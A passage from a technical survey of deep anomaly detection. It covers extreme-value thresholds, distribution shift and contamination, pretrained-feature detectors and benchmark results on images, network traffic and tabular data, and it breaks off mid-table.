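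The choice of kernel width may explain much of the improvement, so the results do not show that the heavier tail caused it. Bourigault and Mandic also tried a Gaussian $g$, which reduces the integral to an ordinary Gaussian kernel with a different width. This version reached 97.6% on ForestCover, more than the full kernel. With kernel density estimation on the synthetic data, it reached an AUROC of 96.6%, while the standard Gaussian kernel reached 20.3%. In the synthetic data, normal points lie on structured curves or surfaces with anomalies scattered around them, so the test does not vary how heavy the tails of the normal data are.

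Clémençon, Fernándes and colleagues (2026), in *Polar Depth for Potentially Heavy-Tailed Data*, start from the structure of power-law data. A depth function ranks points from the middle of a distribution outwards, so a low depth suggests an anomaly. The polar depth of $x$ is the smallest value of

$$P\big(\|X\|\ge\|x\|\ \text{ and }\ \langle X,u\rangle\ge0\big)$$

over all directions $u$ with $\langle x,u\rangle\ge0$. It looks at points at least as far from the origin as $x$, and finds the half-space containing $x$ that holds the fewest of them.

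In many power-law distributions, a vector's length and direction become nearly independent at extreme lengths. The depth of $x$ is then approximately the probability of exceeding its length $\|x\|$, multiplied by a depth for its direction alone. The method estimates both factors from the $k$ longest training vectors, so it can rank inputs beyond all the training data. For example, if 2% of training vectors are longer than 10 and the tail index is 2, the estimated probability of exceeding length 100 is $0.02\times10^{-2}$, or one in 5,000. In tests with 5,000 training points, such extrapolation remained accurate even for depths of one in 50,000.

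The detection tests used two-dimensional synthetic data with 100 normal points and 100 anomalies. In the first setting, the normal points followed a Cauchy distribution (tail index 1) folded into a half-plane. In the second, their distances from the origin had a tail index of 2, and most of them lay within a 90-degree sector. Polar depth detected anomalies about as well as the older halfspace depth among ordinary points, and did better among extreme points for most false alarm rates.

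The extreme anomalies were easy to detect, however, because their lengths had a tail index of only 0.1, which put half of them more than 1,000 times as far out as the smallest permitted length. Ranking points by length alone should give an AUROC of about 91% in the first setting and 95% in the second. Polar depth also suits data that lie mostly on one side of a meaningful origin, such as rainfall or pressure measurements. Computing it exactly takes on the order of $n^{d-2}$ steps for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, which is too many for most deep representations.

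### Setting a threshold beyond the data

With any of these scores, a low false alarm rate requires a threshold far into the tail, where held-out data are scarce. A common rule sets the threshold at the mean plus a few standard deviations. With three standard deviations, 0.13% of Gaussian scores exceed the threshold, but 1.5% of scores with $P(S>s)=s^{-3}$ for $s\ge1$ do, which is about eleven times as many false alarms. An empirical quantile doesn't assume Gaussian scores, but it cannot reach false alarm rates below $1/N$ with $N$ held-out scores.

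Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that for most well-known distributions, the excess over a high cut-off $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(S>s \mid S>u) \approx \left(1+\gamma\,\frac{s-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}.$$

The scale is $\sigma$, and the shape $\gamma$ is positive for a power-law tail, where it equals $1/\beta$. It is zero for a Gaussian or exponential tail and negative if the scores have an upper limit. If a share $p_u$ of normal scores exceeds $u$, the threshold for a false alarm rate $\alpha$ is

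$$t = u + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\right)^{\gamma}-1\right],$$

which becomes $u+\sigma\log(p_u/\alpha)$ when $\gamma=0$. For $u=10$, $\sigma=2$ and $p_u=2\%$, the thresholds are:

| False alarm rate | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=1/3$ | $\gamma=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.01% | 20.6 | 39.1 | 62.6 |

The tail's shape hardly affects the threshold at a tail probability of 1%, but changes it threefold at 0.01%. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) describes a detector that aims for 1%, where the shape matters little. It fits the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 of them. Thirty scores in the top 2% imply about 1,500 in total, so about 15 observed scores already lie beyond the threshold. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026)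 notes that the method can in principle reach tail probabilities below $1/N$, but tests it only at 1% and 0.1%.

*FourStat* (2026) also uses block maxima, an alternative that divides the scores into blocks and fits a related distribution to the largest score in each.

Maximum likelihood can estimate $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ together. If the tail is known to follow a power law, the Hill estimator is simpler. It averages the logarithms of the $k$ largest scores divided by the next largest score, $S_{(k+1)}$:

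$$\hat\gamma = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{S_{(i)}}{S_{(k+1)}}.$$

If the five largest scores are 30, 18, 14, 12 and 11 and the sixth is 10, the Hill estimate is 0.46, which corresponds to a tail index of about 2.2. Its standard error is roughly $\hat\gamma/\sqrt k$, here 0.21, so an estimate from five scores is imprecise. A larger $k$ reduces this error but brings in scores from outside the tail, which biases the estimate. Clémençon and colleagues plot their results for different $k$ and pick the first value where the curve levels off. The Hill estimator gives a positive value even for Gaussian scores, so a positive estimate is not evidence of a power law.

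The shape also depends on whether the detector's score is a distance, its square or its logarithm. If distances have a tail index of 3, squared distances have an index of 1.5, and their $\gamma$ is twice as large. Logarithms of the distances have an exponential tail, with $\gamma=0$. All three scores rank inputs identically, so a threshold extrapolated on the logarithmic scale can be converted back, and this may be more stable. The fit should use held-out normal scores, because a few unlabelled anomalies among the largest scores would make the tail look heavier and raise the threshold.

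## What happens when normal data shift or the training set is contaminated?

A threshold set on held-out normal scores gives the intended false alarm rate only if later normal data resemble the held-out data. New lamps, a change of season or a software update can change normal data even when nothing has gone wrong. The training set may also contain unnoticed anomalies, which the detector may learn to accept as normal.

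### Harmless changes and anomalies can look the same

If the normal data are cats, a dog is an anomaly, while a new breed of cat is a change in the normal data that the detector should learn to accept. Ruff and colleagues draw this distinction but note that the methods for detecting the two are essentially the same. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) similarly describes anomalies as a kind of shift away from the normal distribution, so the detector has to tell one kind of shift from another.

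A score based only on distance or density cannot distinguish a harmless shift in normal data from a real anomaly that looks the same. For example, a factory camera may start to produce darker images because the lamp is ageing or because an oven is scorching the parts. If both causes can produce the same image, that image gets the same score.

The detector therefore needs an assumption about which changes are harmless. An engineer could train it to ignore overall brightness, for example by adding darkened copies of the training images. It would then accept images taken under the ageing lamp, but also miss a part the oven had scorched evenly. Extra information, such as a reading of the lamp's output, could distinguish the two cases.

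### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Take 100 independent standard Gaussian features, and flag an input if its squared distance from the centre exceeds 124.3. This gives a false alarm rate of 5%. Now suppose that every feature's mean moves by half a standard deviation. The expected squared distance rises from 100 to

$$100 + 100\times 0.5^2 = 125,$$

which is just above the threshold, so the detector flags about half of all normal inputs. With a single feature and a cut-off of ±1.96, the same shift would raise the false alarm rate only from 5% to 7.9%. Small shifts add up across features, just as many weak departures can add up to a detectable anomaly.

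A change in spread has a similar effect. If every feature's standard deviation rises by 10%, the false alarm rate becomes 41%. If it falls by 10%, perhaps because new sensors are less noisy, false alarms almost disappear, but the detector also misses more anomalies. It used to flag half of the anomalies that move every feature by 0.5, and now it flags only 11% of them.

### Calibration on held-out data

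Conformal calibration controls the false alarm rate without assuming any particular shape for the data. After training, one computes the scores $s_1,\dots,s_N$ of $N$ held-out normal inputs. The conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{N+1},$$

and the detector flags $x$ if $p(x)\le\alpha$. With 99 held-out inputs and $\alpha=0.05$, it flags a new input if at most four of the held-out inputs score at least as high.

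The probability of flagging a normal input is then at most $\alpha$, provided that the held-out scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. In the example, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of being among the top five. Ties can only lower this probability.

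The guarantee holds in any dimension, for any tail and for any score, even random scores, which detect only 5% of anomalies. It applies to the average false alarm rate over possible held-out sets. Across sets of 99 inputs, the actual rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points around 5%, and across sets of 999, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. In simulations in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021), the rate settled at its 5% target as the validation set grew from 100 to 10,000 normal inputs.

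Calibrating on training scores is riskier, because a model usually fits its own training data better than new data. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* reports false alarm rates for thresholds extrapolated from training scores, with a target of 1%. On held-out data, the rate was between 1.0% and 1.8% for six datasets, but 4.1% for Optdigits, a set of handwritten digits with 64 features. The paper attributes the Optdigits result to the difficulty of estimating a density in high dimension, though reusing the training scores may have contributed.

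Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. In the example with 100 features, the threshold stays at about 124.3 however much old data is used, and the detector still flags half of the shifted inputs. Dependence between inputs can cause problems even without a lasting shift. For example, a thousand video frames from one morning cover only that morning's lighting.

Recalibrating on recent normal data would raise the threshold to about 155 and bring the false alarm rate back to 5%, but it would not correct how inputs are ranked. An anomaly that moves every feature back to its old mean would still score lower than most normal inputs, because it lies near the old centre.

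### Ten years of network traffic

Rankings can also reverse like this in real data. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from connections to 348 honeypots at Kyoto University between November 2006 and December 2015. A honeypot is a decoy computer that requests no connections, so almost all the traffic it receives is unsolicited and counts as malicious. Anomalies make up 89.5% of the data, and each connection has 14 features, such as its duration and the type of service.

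They trained detectors on data from 2006–2010 and tested them on other data from the same years, then on 2011–2013 and 2014–2015. The AUROCs included:

| Method | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 92.7% | 87.0% | 34.5% |
| Local outlier factor | 91.5% | 79.3% | 35.0% |
| Isolation forest | 86.1% | 75.3% | 27.2% |
| One-class SVM | 76.9% | 71.4% | 49.6% |
| COPOD | 85.6% | 54.2% | 50.4% |
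| Autoencoder | 81.0% | 44.1% | 20.0% |

The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, and COPOD combines the tail probabilities of individual features. Deep SVDD had the highest score in the first two periods, but in 2014–2015 it usually ranked normal traffic as more anomalous than attacks. Even COPOD, which had the best score of the study's 11 methods for those years, performed at chance level.

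Dragoi and colleagues trace part of the collapse to DNS traffic (requests that look up internet addresses), whose share rose from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. They also measured distances between the yearly datasets and found that normal traffic in 2014–2015 had moved far from the normal traffic of the training years, while attacks had come to resemble that earlier normal traffic. A new threshold cannot help, since AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The benchmark covers a single network with an unusually high share of attacks, so other systems may deteriorate more slowly or in other ways.

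### Shifted images

Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, trained detectors on normal images from four datasets and tested them on original and altered images. For MNIST digits, the altered set was MNIST-M, in which coloured patches overlay the digits. For PACS photographs, it was art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For MVTec's product photographs and CIFAR-10, they changed brightness or contrast, or added blur or noise. The table gives AUROCs on original and altered images, averaged over the types of alteration.

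| Data | Deep SVDD | Reverse distillation | Generalised normality learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.7% → 49.9% | 98.9% → 58.1% | 96.9% → 70.9% |
| PACS | 40.9% → 44.7% | 81.5% → 58.8% | 87.7% → 65.3% |
| MVTec | 70.0% → 58.3% | 98.6% → 94.9% | 98.0% → 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% → 57.9% | 84.6% → 66.7% | 82.3% → 67.4% |

Reverse distillation trains one network to reconstruct the features of a fixed, pretrained network, and scores an image by how much the two sets of features differ. Cao and colleagues build on it with generalised normality learning. They report gains of over 10 points under shift, but in the table the gain over reverse distillation is that large only on the digits. On CIFAR-10 the average gain is less than one point.

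These AUROCs compare altered normal images with altered anomalies. A shift that raises all scores by the same amount therefore leaves the AUROC unchanged, even though it could push half of the normal images over the old threshold.

The proposed method changes both training and testing. During training, an extra loss pulls the features of an image towards those of two altered copies. Cao and colleagues chose by hand which alterations to treat as harmless, leaving out those, such as shearing, that could turn a normal image into an anomaly.

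At test time, the method adjusts the features of each new image to resemble those of a randomly chosen normal training image. It sorts both sets of feature values and mixes values of equal rank:

$$c_{(i)} \leftarrow (1-a)\,c_{(i)} + a\,v_{(i)},$$

where $c_{(i)}$ and $v_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest values for the new image and the training image. With $a=0.5$, new values of 2, 8 and 5 and training values of 1, 2 and 3, the result is 1.5, 5.5 and 3.5. The order of the new values survives, but their overall level and spread move towards those of the training image. At $a=1$ only the order would be left.

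On PACS, the training change alone raised the average AUROC on altered images from 58.8% to 61.7%, the test-time change alone to 61.1%, and both together to 65.3%. But test-time matching can also hide defects that show up mainly as a change in the level or spread of the features, such as an even discolouration, because it removes part of that change.

### Retraining can absorb anomalies

Another way to adapt is to retrain on newer data. Dragoi and colleagues compared three ways of doing so with a small language model that predicts masked features of a connection. They retrained it from scratch on all the years so far, fine-tuned the existing model on each new year, or used distillation, which trains a fresh model each year to fit the new data and match the previous model's predictions. After training on 2006–2010, the distilled model had the best AUROC in every later year, by about 3 percentage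 points on average, a small gain compared with the losses in the benchmark. None of the models had trained on data from after 2010, so the experiment tests robustness to later shifts.

Retraining on recent data can also make a detector treat a developing fault as normal. Suppose wear on a bearing moves a vibration reading by 0.02 standard deviations a day. A detector with a fixed centre and a cut-off of ±1.96 flags half of the readings after 98 days and almost all of them by the end of a year. If the detector instead moves its centre 5% of the way towards each day's average, the centre trails the reading by only $0.02/0.05=0.4$ standard deviations. After a year, the reading has moved by 7.3 standard deviations, but this detector flags only about 7% of readings, compared with 5% for a healthy bearing.

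Slower adaptation reduces this risk, but harmless shifts then affect the detector for longer. An operator can keep an old version running alongside the new one and have someone inspect the inputs that only the old one flags. In the bearing example, that would soon be nearly every reading.

### Monitoring windows of data

An operator can also test whether a recent window of inputs, taken together, differs from the training data. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* fits a mixture of Gaussians to normal data and treats each component as a known regime. Its drift statistic is the share of points in the window that lie outside every regime:

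$$U(W) = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\Big[\min_k \Delta_k(x_i) > r\Big],$$

where $m$ is the number of points in the window and $\Delta_k$ is the Mahalanobis distance to component $k$, without the square.

A common choice for the radius is $r=3$, by analogy with three standard deviations in one dimension. This fails in high dimension because normal points lie in a thin shell away from the centre of their component. With 36 or 64 features, practically all of them are more than 3 units from the centre, so the statistic is close to 1 for all windows. The paper instead sets $r$ to the square root of the 99th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which is about 4.1 for 6 features and 9.7 for 64. If the model fits, about 1% of normal points then lie outside this radius.

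The experiments compared clean windows with windows in which 10% of the points were anomalies. With the new radius, the AUROC for distinguishing the two rose from 0.50 to 1.00 on Satellite, which has 36 features, and from 0.50 to 0.89 on Optdigits. Across seven datasets, the statistic did about as well as standard tests that compare two samples directly. It did better when anomalies were rare, averaging an AUROC of 0.86 at 2% contamination, compared with 0.73 for the best direct test.

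In a clean window of 500 points, about five lie outside the radius, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Ten anomalies outside the radius would triple that count but hardly change the window's average. The average negative log density under the same mixture also reached 0.86, so the advantage at low contamination comes from scoring individual points under a model of normal data.

The statistic cannot detect a change in how often known regimes occur, such as a rise in night-time traffic from 20% to 60% of the total. On three datasets where only these proportions changed, its AUROC was 0.47, 0.17 and 0.01. Maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares two samples through a kernel, scored at least 0.98.

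A drift alarm also does not identify the cause. In the example with 100 features, the shift of half a standard deviation would put about 26% of points outside the radius instead of 1%, so a single window would reveal it. The count would be the same whether new sensors or a fault caused the shift, so someone would have to find out which before retraining.

### How contamination moves the boundary

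When a share $\eta$ of the training data consists of anomalies with density $p^-$, the damage depends on the shape of $p^-$. Patra and Ben Taieb cite an analysis of 57 benchmark datasets in which the median share of anomalies was 5%, so this example uses $\eta=0.05$, with standard Gaussian normal data. Without contamination, the boundary that leaves out a share $\alpha=0.05$ of normal data is ±1.96.

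If the anomalies are spread evenly from −10 to 10, they add the same small constant to the density everywhere. The ranking of inputs doesn't change, but the smallest interval holding 95% of the training data widens to ±2.48. The false alarm rate falls to about 1.3%, and the detector misses 25% of such anomalies instead of 20%. Setting $\alpha$ to 8.8% would restore the original boundary, but choosing that value requires knowing $\eta$.

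The outcome is worse if the same 5% form a tight cluster, say around 6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The density at the cluster's centre is about 0.20, well above the clean threshold of 0.058. The smallest set holding 95% of the training data now includes a separate interval around 6, and the detector accepts about 90% of new anomalies from the cluster. Ruff and colleagues note that a larger $\alpha$ generally makes a detector more robust to contamination but causes more false alarms. Here, a detector that excluded the whole cluster would also reject 26% of normal inputs.

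Contamination in the calibration set also raises the threshold. Suppose 20 of 999 held-out inputs are unnoticed anomalies and have the highest scores. At $\alpha=0.05$, the conformal rule then flags only about 3% of normal inputs, and anomalies with moderate scores are more likely to go undetected.

The soft boundary of Deep SVDD can tolerate some contamination, since the $\nu$-property allows up to a share $\nu$ of training points to lie outside the sphere. If $\nu$ is at least the contamination rate $\eta$ and the anomalies are the points furthest from the center, the sphere can exclude all of them. With $\nu=0.01$ and 5% contamination, at least four in five of the training anomalies must lie inside the sphere or on its boundary.

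Even a well-chosen $\nu$ doesn't protect the network from contamination. Points inside the sphere add nothing to the distance loss, so if only anomalies lie outside, that loss trains the network only to bring them closer. Under the one-class objective, anomalies that make up 5% of the points and lie ten times as far from the center as the rest account for about 34% of the total pull toward the center. In both cases, the network may learn to ignore the features that set these anomalies apart.

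### Correcting a contaminated detector

Some methods remove suspected anomalies from the training set and retrain. According to Patra and Ben Taieb, most of these methods require the contamination rate, which is rarely available. Filtering could also discard rare but normal subgroups, such as scans from a small hospital.

Their own method, EPHAD, leaves the trained detector alone and adjusts its output. It uses a second source of evidence, $T(x)$, which is higher for inputs that seem more normal. If $\hat p$ is the density learned from contaminated data, the adjusted density is

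$$\tilde p(x) = \frac{\hat p(x)\,e^{T(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the total probability 1. A small $\beta$ gives more weight to the evidence, and a large one gives more to the original detector. For a detector that produces only a score, EPHAD adds $T(x)/\beta$ to its normality score. With perfect evidence, equal to 1 for normal inputs and 0 for anomalies, and the default $\beta=0.5$, the adjustment would reduce the anomalies' share of the probability from 10% to 1.5%.

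The evidence available in practice is imperfect. For images, Patra and Ben Taieb used CLIP, a network trained on images and text, to compare each image with written descriptions of normal and abnormal examples. For tabular data, they used methods such as the local outlier factor, computed on the test data. The table gives some of the AUROCs at 10% contamination.

| Detector and data | Original | With EPHAD | Evidence alone |
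|---|---|---|---|
| CFLOW (a normalising flow), CIFAR-10 | 65.5% | 97.4% | 98.6% |
| FastFlow (a normalising flow), MVTec | 84.2% | 87.7% | 86.3% |
| Reverse distillation, Real-IAD | 89.1% | 69.4% | 65.7% |
| Deep SVDD, Glass | 64.5% | 80.9% | 77.5% |
| Deep SVDD, Letter | 50.5% | 61.3% | 83.2% |
| Deep SVDD, Pendigits | 74.9% | 72.7% | 47.2% |

The adjusted detector sometimes outperforms both the original detector and the evidence alone, as on Glass. On CIFAR-10, however, CLIP alone scored higher than all seven adjusted detectors. On Real-IAD, a collection of industrial images, adjusting reverse distillation with weak evidence lowered its score by almost 20 points. Setting $\beta$ automatically recovered only about three of those points.

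The mathematics also suggests that much of the gain comes from CLIP's outside knowledge. Patra and Ben Taieb prove that the adjustment brings the density closer to that of normal data, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\!\left[\frac{T(x)}{\beta}\right] > \log Z .$$

If the training data are clean and the model fits them exactly, $Z$ is the average of $e^{T(x)/\beta}$ over normal data. By Jensen's inequality, $\log Z$ is then at least as large as the left side, so the adjustment can't improve the density. Yet in the experiments, the adjustment raised the AUROC of most detectors even at 0% contamination.

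The industrial image tests may also overstate how much contamination harms detectors in use. The anomalies added to the training set stayed in the test set, so detectors were tested on some of the same anomalous images they had been trained to treat as normal. This probably explains why PatchCore, which compares new images with stored features of its training images, scored 27.2% on one of these collections, far below chance.

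### Bias from labelled anomalies

People who investigate alarms produce labelled anomalies, which methods such as Deep SAD can use in training. Ye and colleagues tested whether these labels help detect other kinds of anomaly. They trained Deep SVDD on one normal class, and Deep SAD on the same class plus labelled anomalies from one other class. They set both thresholds for the same false alarm rate and compared the share of anomalies each detector caught in each remaining class.

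Labelled anomalies helped the detector catch similar anomalies, but those that resembled normal data could make it worse at catching other kinds. With tops from Fashion-MNIST as the normal class and shirts as the labelled anomalies, detection improved for pullovers but stayed the same or got worse for dissimilar classes such as boots. In data on misuse of the cellular radio spectrum, the share of anomalies caught rose from almost zero to over 93% for the labelled class and a similar one, but fell by over 50% for two others.

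Labelled anomalies that looked very different from normal data did less harm. With sneakers as the labelled class, Deep SAD caught at least 80% of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and its results for the other classes were roughly stable. Using both shirts and sneakers as labelled anomalies improved detection of most classes, but Deep SAD still caught a smaller share of trousers.

Labels from past alarms are especially likely to be unrepresentative, because they include only anomalies that the detector flagged. An operator can reduce this bias by also checking a random sample of accepted inputs. That sample has to be large when anomalies are rare. If one accepted input in a thousand is an anomaly, the operator needs to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

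### Validation in time order

A random split puts data from the same period in both the training set and the test set, so it cannot show how a detector copes with later data. In the Kyoto benchmark, testing on the training years gave Deep SVDD an AUROC of 92.7%, compared with 34.5% on 2014–2015. Time-ordered validation imitates actual use:

1. Train the detector on the oldest data.
2. Set the threshold on normal data from the following period.
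3. Keep both fixed and test on each later month separately.
4. Move all the periods forward and repeat, using the retraining schedule planned for actual use.

The monthly results should include both AUROC and the false alarm rate at the fixed threshold. If false alarms rise while AUROC holds steady, recalibration may be enough. If AUROC falls, the detector needs new features or new training data. Reporting the share of each known anomaly type that the detector catches also helps, since an average can hide the losses that Ye and colleagues found.

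Testing on past data can reveal only the kinds of shift that have already happened. An operator who tested Deep SVDD on the Kyoto traffic of 2011–2013 would have seen an AUROC of 87.0% and might reasonably have deployed it just before DNS traffic jumped in 2014.

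## How well do these detectors perform, and what accounts for the scores?

Most published scores come from benchmarks with clean training data and no distribution shift. Even under these favourable conditions, Deep SVDD averaged only 64.8% on one-class CIFAR-10 in 2018. Detectors built on pretrained networks have since passed 96%, often with a simpler boundary than Deep SVDD's trained hypersphere, so most of the improvement on images seems to come from the pretrained representation.

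### Pretrained features with a simple score

Gui, Wu and Fan (2021), in *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection*, started from large networks that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Their simplest detector does not train a network on the normal data at all:

1. Pass the normal training images through the pretrained network and store their feature vectors.
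2. For a new image, find the $k$ stored vectors closest to it in direction.
3. Average those vectors, and score the image by 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its own vector and the average.

The table compares this detector with others by average AUROC. Gui and colleagues copied the other methods' results from earlier papers where they could.

| Detector | Use of the normal images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | MVTec AD |
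|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | Train a network | 64.8% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 77.9% |
| MHRot | Train a network | 90.1% | 80.1% | 93.2% | 65.5% |
| DN2 | Compare pretrained features | 92.5% | 94.1% | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| PANDA | Adjust a pretrained network | 96.2% | 94.1% | 95.6% | 86.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour direction | Compare pretrained features | 96.6% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 89.4% |
| The same, with a trained projection | Adjust pretrained features | 97.0% | 96.5% | 95.5% | 89.9% |

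Adapting the features to the normal class improved the nearest-neighbour detector's score by at most half a point. Adaptation also brings back the risk of collapse. PANDA adjusts its network with a loss modelled on Deep SVDD, and has to limit how far the weights move to stop all features from shrinking to the centre. Gui and colleagues multiply the features by a trained matrix, which could shrink to zero, so they add a penalty for moving features away from their pretrained positions. A more flexible projection, with two linear layers and a ReLU between them, scored 96.4% on CIFAR-10 and 95.2% on CIFAR-100, both lower than with no adaptation.

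A detector can learn a better representation without outside images. MHRot trains on normal images alone, learning to recognise which geometric transformation each image has undergone. On CIFAR-10, it closed about 25 points of the 32-point gap between Deep SVDD and the best pretrained detector. On MVTec's product photographs, however, it scored lower than Deep SVDD, perhaps because features that help to recognise a rotation are of little use for finding a scratch.

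The choice of score still matters. DN2 also uses pretrained features without adaptation, but it scored 4.1 points lower on CIFAR-10 than the nearest-neighbour direction. The comparison with Deep SVDD also changes several things at once, since the pretrained networks were much larger than its three convolutional layers. Müller and Hein's tests of the Mahalanobis detector isolate the effect of the representation better, because only the network changed while the score and the photographs stayed the same. The miss rate ranged from about 26% to 96% among the networks in the earlier table.

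Pretraining also gives the detector information about the anomalies. ImageNet's labels include many breeds of dog, several kinds of cat, and airliners, trucks and frogs. A network trained on them has already learned to separate most of the CIFAR-10 classes, including those the benchmark treats as anomalous. CLIP's 98.6% on CIFAR-10 in Patra and Ben Taieb's tests also relied on information about the anomalies, because the tests used written descriptions of abnormal images as well as normal ones.

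### A few example anomalies

Detectors can also draw on outside knowledge by training with auxiliary outliers, which are images known not to be normal but not taken from the test's anomaly classes. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* tested how many are needed. For CIFAR-10, the auxiliary images came from a collection of 80 million small photographs with all CIFAR images removed. For a second benchmark, with 30 ImageNet classes, they came from other ImageNet categories.

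The experiments included an ordinary classifier, which separates normal from auxiliary images with a plane in representation space. They also included a hypersphere classifier, whose loss for an image with representation $\phi(x)$ is

$$\|\phi(x)\|^2 \ \text{ if } x \text{ is normal}, \qquad -\log\!\big(1-e^{-\|\phi(x)\|^2}\big) \ \text{ if } x \text{ is an auxiliary outlier}.$$

Without outliers, this loss is the Deep SVDD distance term with the centre at zero. An outlier at a squared distance of 4 adds only 0.02 to the loss, while one at 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss grows without limit as an outlier approaches the centre, so training with outliers rules out exact collapse. It grows more slowly than in Deep SAD, where an outlier at a squared distance of 0.01 adds 100.

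With large sets of auxiliary images, the average AUROCs were:

| Method | Boundary | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 30 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SAD | Sphere | 94.5% | 96.7% |
| Hypersphere classifier | Sphere | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Ordinary classifier | Plane | 96.1% | 97.7% |

Replacing the sphere with a plane changed the AUROC by less than half a point, while the training images mattered far more. With only 64 auxiliary images, the ordinary classifier beat the previous best result on the ImageNet benchmark, which was 85.7% from a transformation-based method that used tens of thousands of auxiliary images. On CIFAR-10, 128 auxiliary images were enough to compete with the best methods trained on normal data alone. With very few auxiliary images, the hypersphere classifier did better than the ordinary one.

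These results are hard to reconcile with a uniform prior on anomalies. Almost every point in the space of possible images looks like random noise, whereas the test anomalies are photographs of objects. If anomalies could appear anywhere in that space, 64 examples would provide almost no information about them. In the terms of Steinwart and colleagues, the useful reference distribution for this benchmark is natural photographs, which a small sample represents much better than uniform noise does. Even auxiliary images from a single class absent from the test worked surprisingly well.

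The paper attributes this to the many scales of detail in a photograph, which let one image supply many examples of what normal images do not contain. In a test of this explanation, the 64 auxiliary images were blurred while the normal ones were left sharp. Detection performance on ImageNet fell quickly, even with slight blurring. The drop fits the explanation, but the classifier could also have learned to separate the two training groups by sharpness alone, in which case it would accept sharp anomalies in the test.

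The paper does not recommend an ordinary classifier for anomaly detection in general. Such a classifier separates the two training groups with a plane, which leaves half of the representation space on the normal side, including regions far from any normal image. An input unlike either group could therefore be classified as normal. On MNIST digits, with handwritten letters as the auxiliary images, the hypersphere classifier outperformed the ordinary one at every degree of blurring. Anomalies from a broken sensor or deliberate fraud may also look nothing like a random sample of photographs.

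### Industrial inspection

In factory images, anomalies are usually small defects in products that otherwise look normal. MVTec AD contains 15 classes of objects and textures, such as cables, screws and leather, and VisA contains 12, such as candles and circuit boards. Pretrained features help here too. In tests by Cao and colleagues, reverse distillation, which uses such features, scored far higher than Deep SVDD on unaltered MVTec images.

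Abu Zaid and colleagues tested how much the density model matters with the features fixed. They took three detectors that fit a normalising flow to the features of a frozen ImageNet network, and replaced each flow with a uniformly scaling one, whose density depends only on distance from the centre. To do this, they switched to additive coupling layers and inserted general linear layers between them. They kept the original papers' settings and did not tune them for any product, so the scores are lower than the best published ones.

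The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing defective from intact products. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over three runs, averaged over the classes.

| Detector | MVTec AD, standard flow | MVTec AD, uniform scaling | VisA, standard flow | VisA, uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | 91.3 ± 1.5% | 91.0 ± 0.9% | 88.0 ± 1.7% | 87.7 ± 0.6% |
| U-Flow | 92.7 ± 4.6% | 94.5 ± 0.6% | 84.6 ± 6.7% | 85.6 ± 0.6% |
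| CFlow | 72.5 ± 12.8% | 90.8 ± 1.1% | 82.5 ± 8.3% | 88.4 ± 0.9% |

The replacement made every detector more consistent between runs. About two-thirds of CFlow's large gain on MVTec comes from metal nuts, toothbrushes and tiles, the three classes where the standard flow averaged below chance. On metal nuts, the new flow raised the AUROC from 32.6%, with a standard deviation of 42.6 points, to 99.3%.

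Averages also hide losses in individual classes. FastFlow's average on MVTec barely changed, but its AUROC fell in 11 of the 15 classes, including a drop from 91.8% to 71.0% on cables. Large gains on hazelnuts, screws and toothbrushes offset these losses. CFlow's AUROC fell from 97.7% to 72.1% on grids. A factory that makes only one of these products should therefore test the replacement on that product.

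A further test used the additive coupling layers without the extra linear layers. CFlow kept almost all of its gain and U-Flow gained slightly more than with the full replacement, but FastFlow's average fell by 7.1 points. FastFlow used the smallest pretrained network of the three, and Abu Zaid and colleagues suggest that such lightweight designs need the flexibility of the linear layers.

They also measured how well each detector located defects by computing AUROC over individual pixels. On MVTec, uniform scaling raised this score by about one point for each detector, to between 96.6% and 97.0%. On VisA, it raised FastFlow's score from 96.3% to 98.8% and left U-Flow's almost unchanged. The standard CFlow scored 95.4% on MVTec pixels but only 72.5% on whole images, so a high pixel score does not mean that a detector can identify defective products.

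### Tabular data

Pretrained features are less readily available for tables of measurements, where the columns mean different things in every dataset. The standard test for such data is ADBench, a collection of datasets from fields such as finance and healthcare. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 methods on 46 of these datasets, using four kinds of artificial anomaly.

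| Kind of anomaly | What sets it apart | Methods that did well |
|---|---|---|
| Global | It lies far from the rest of the data | Nearly all, with nearest neighbours first |
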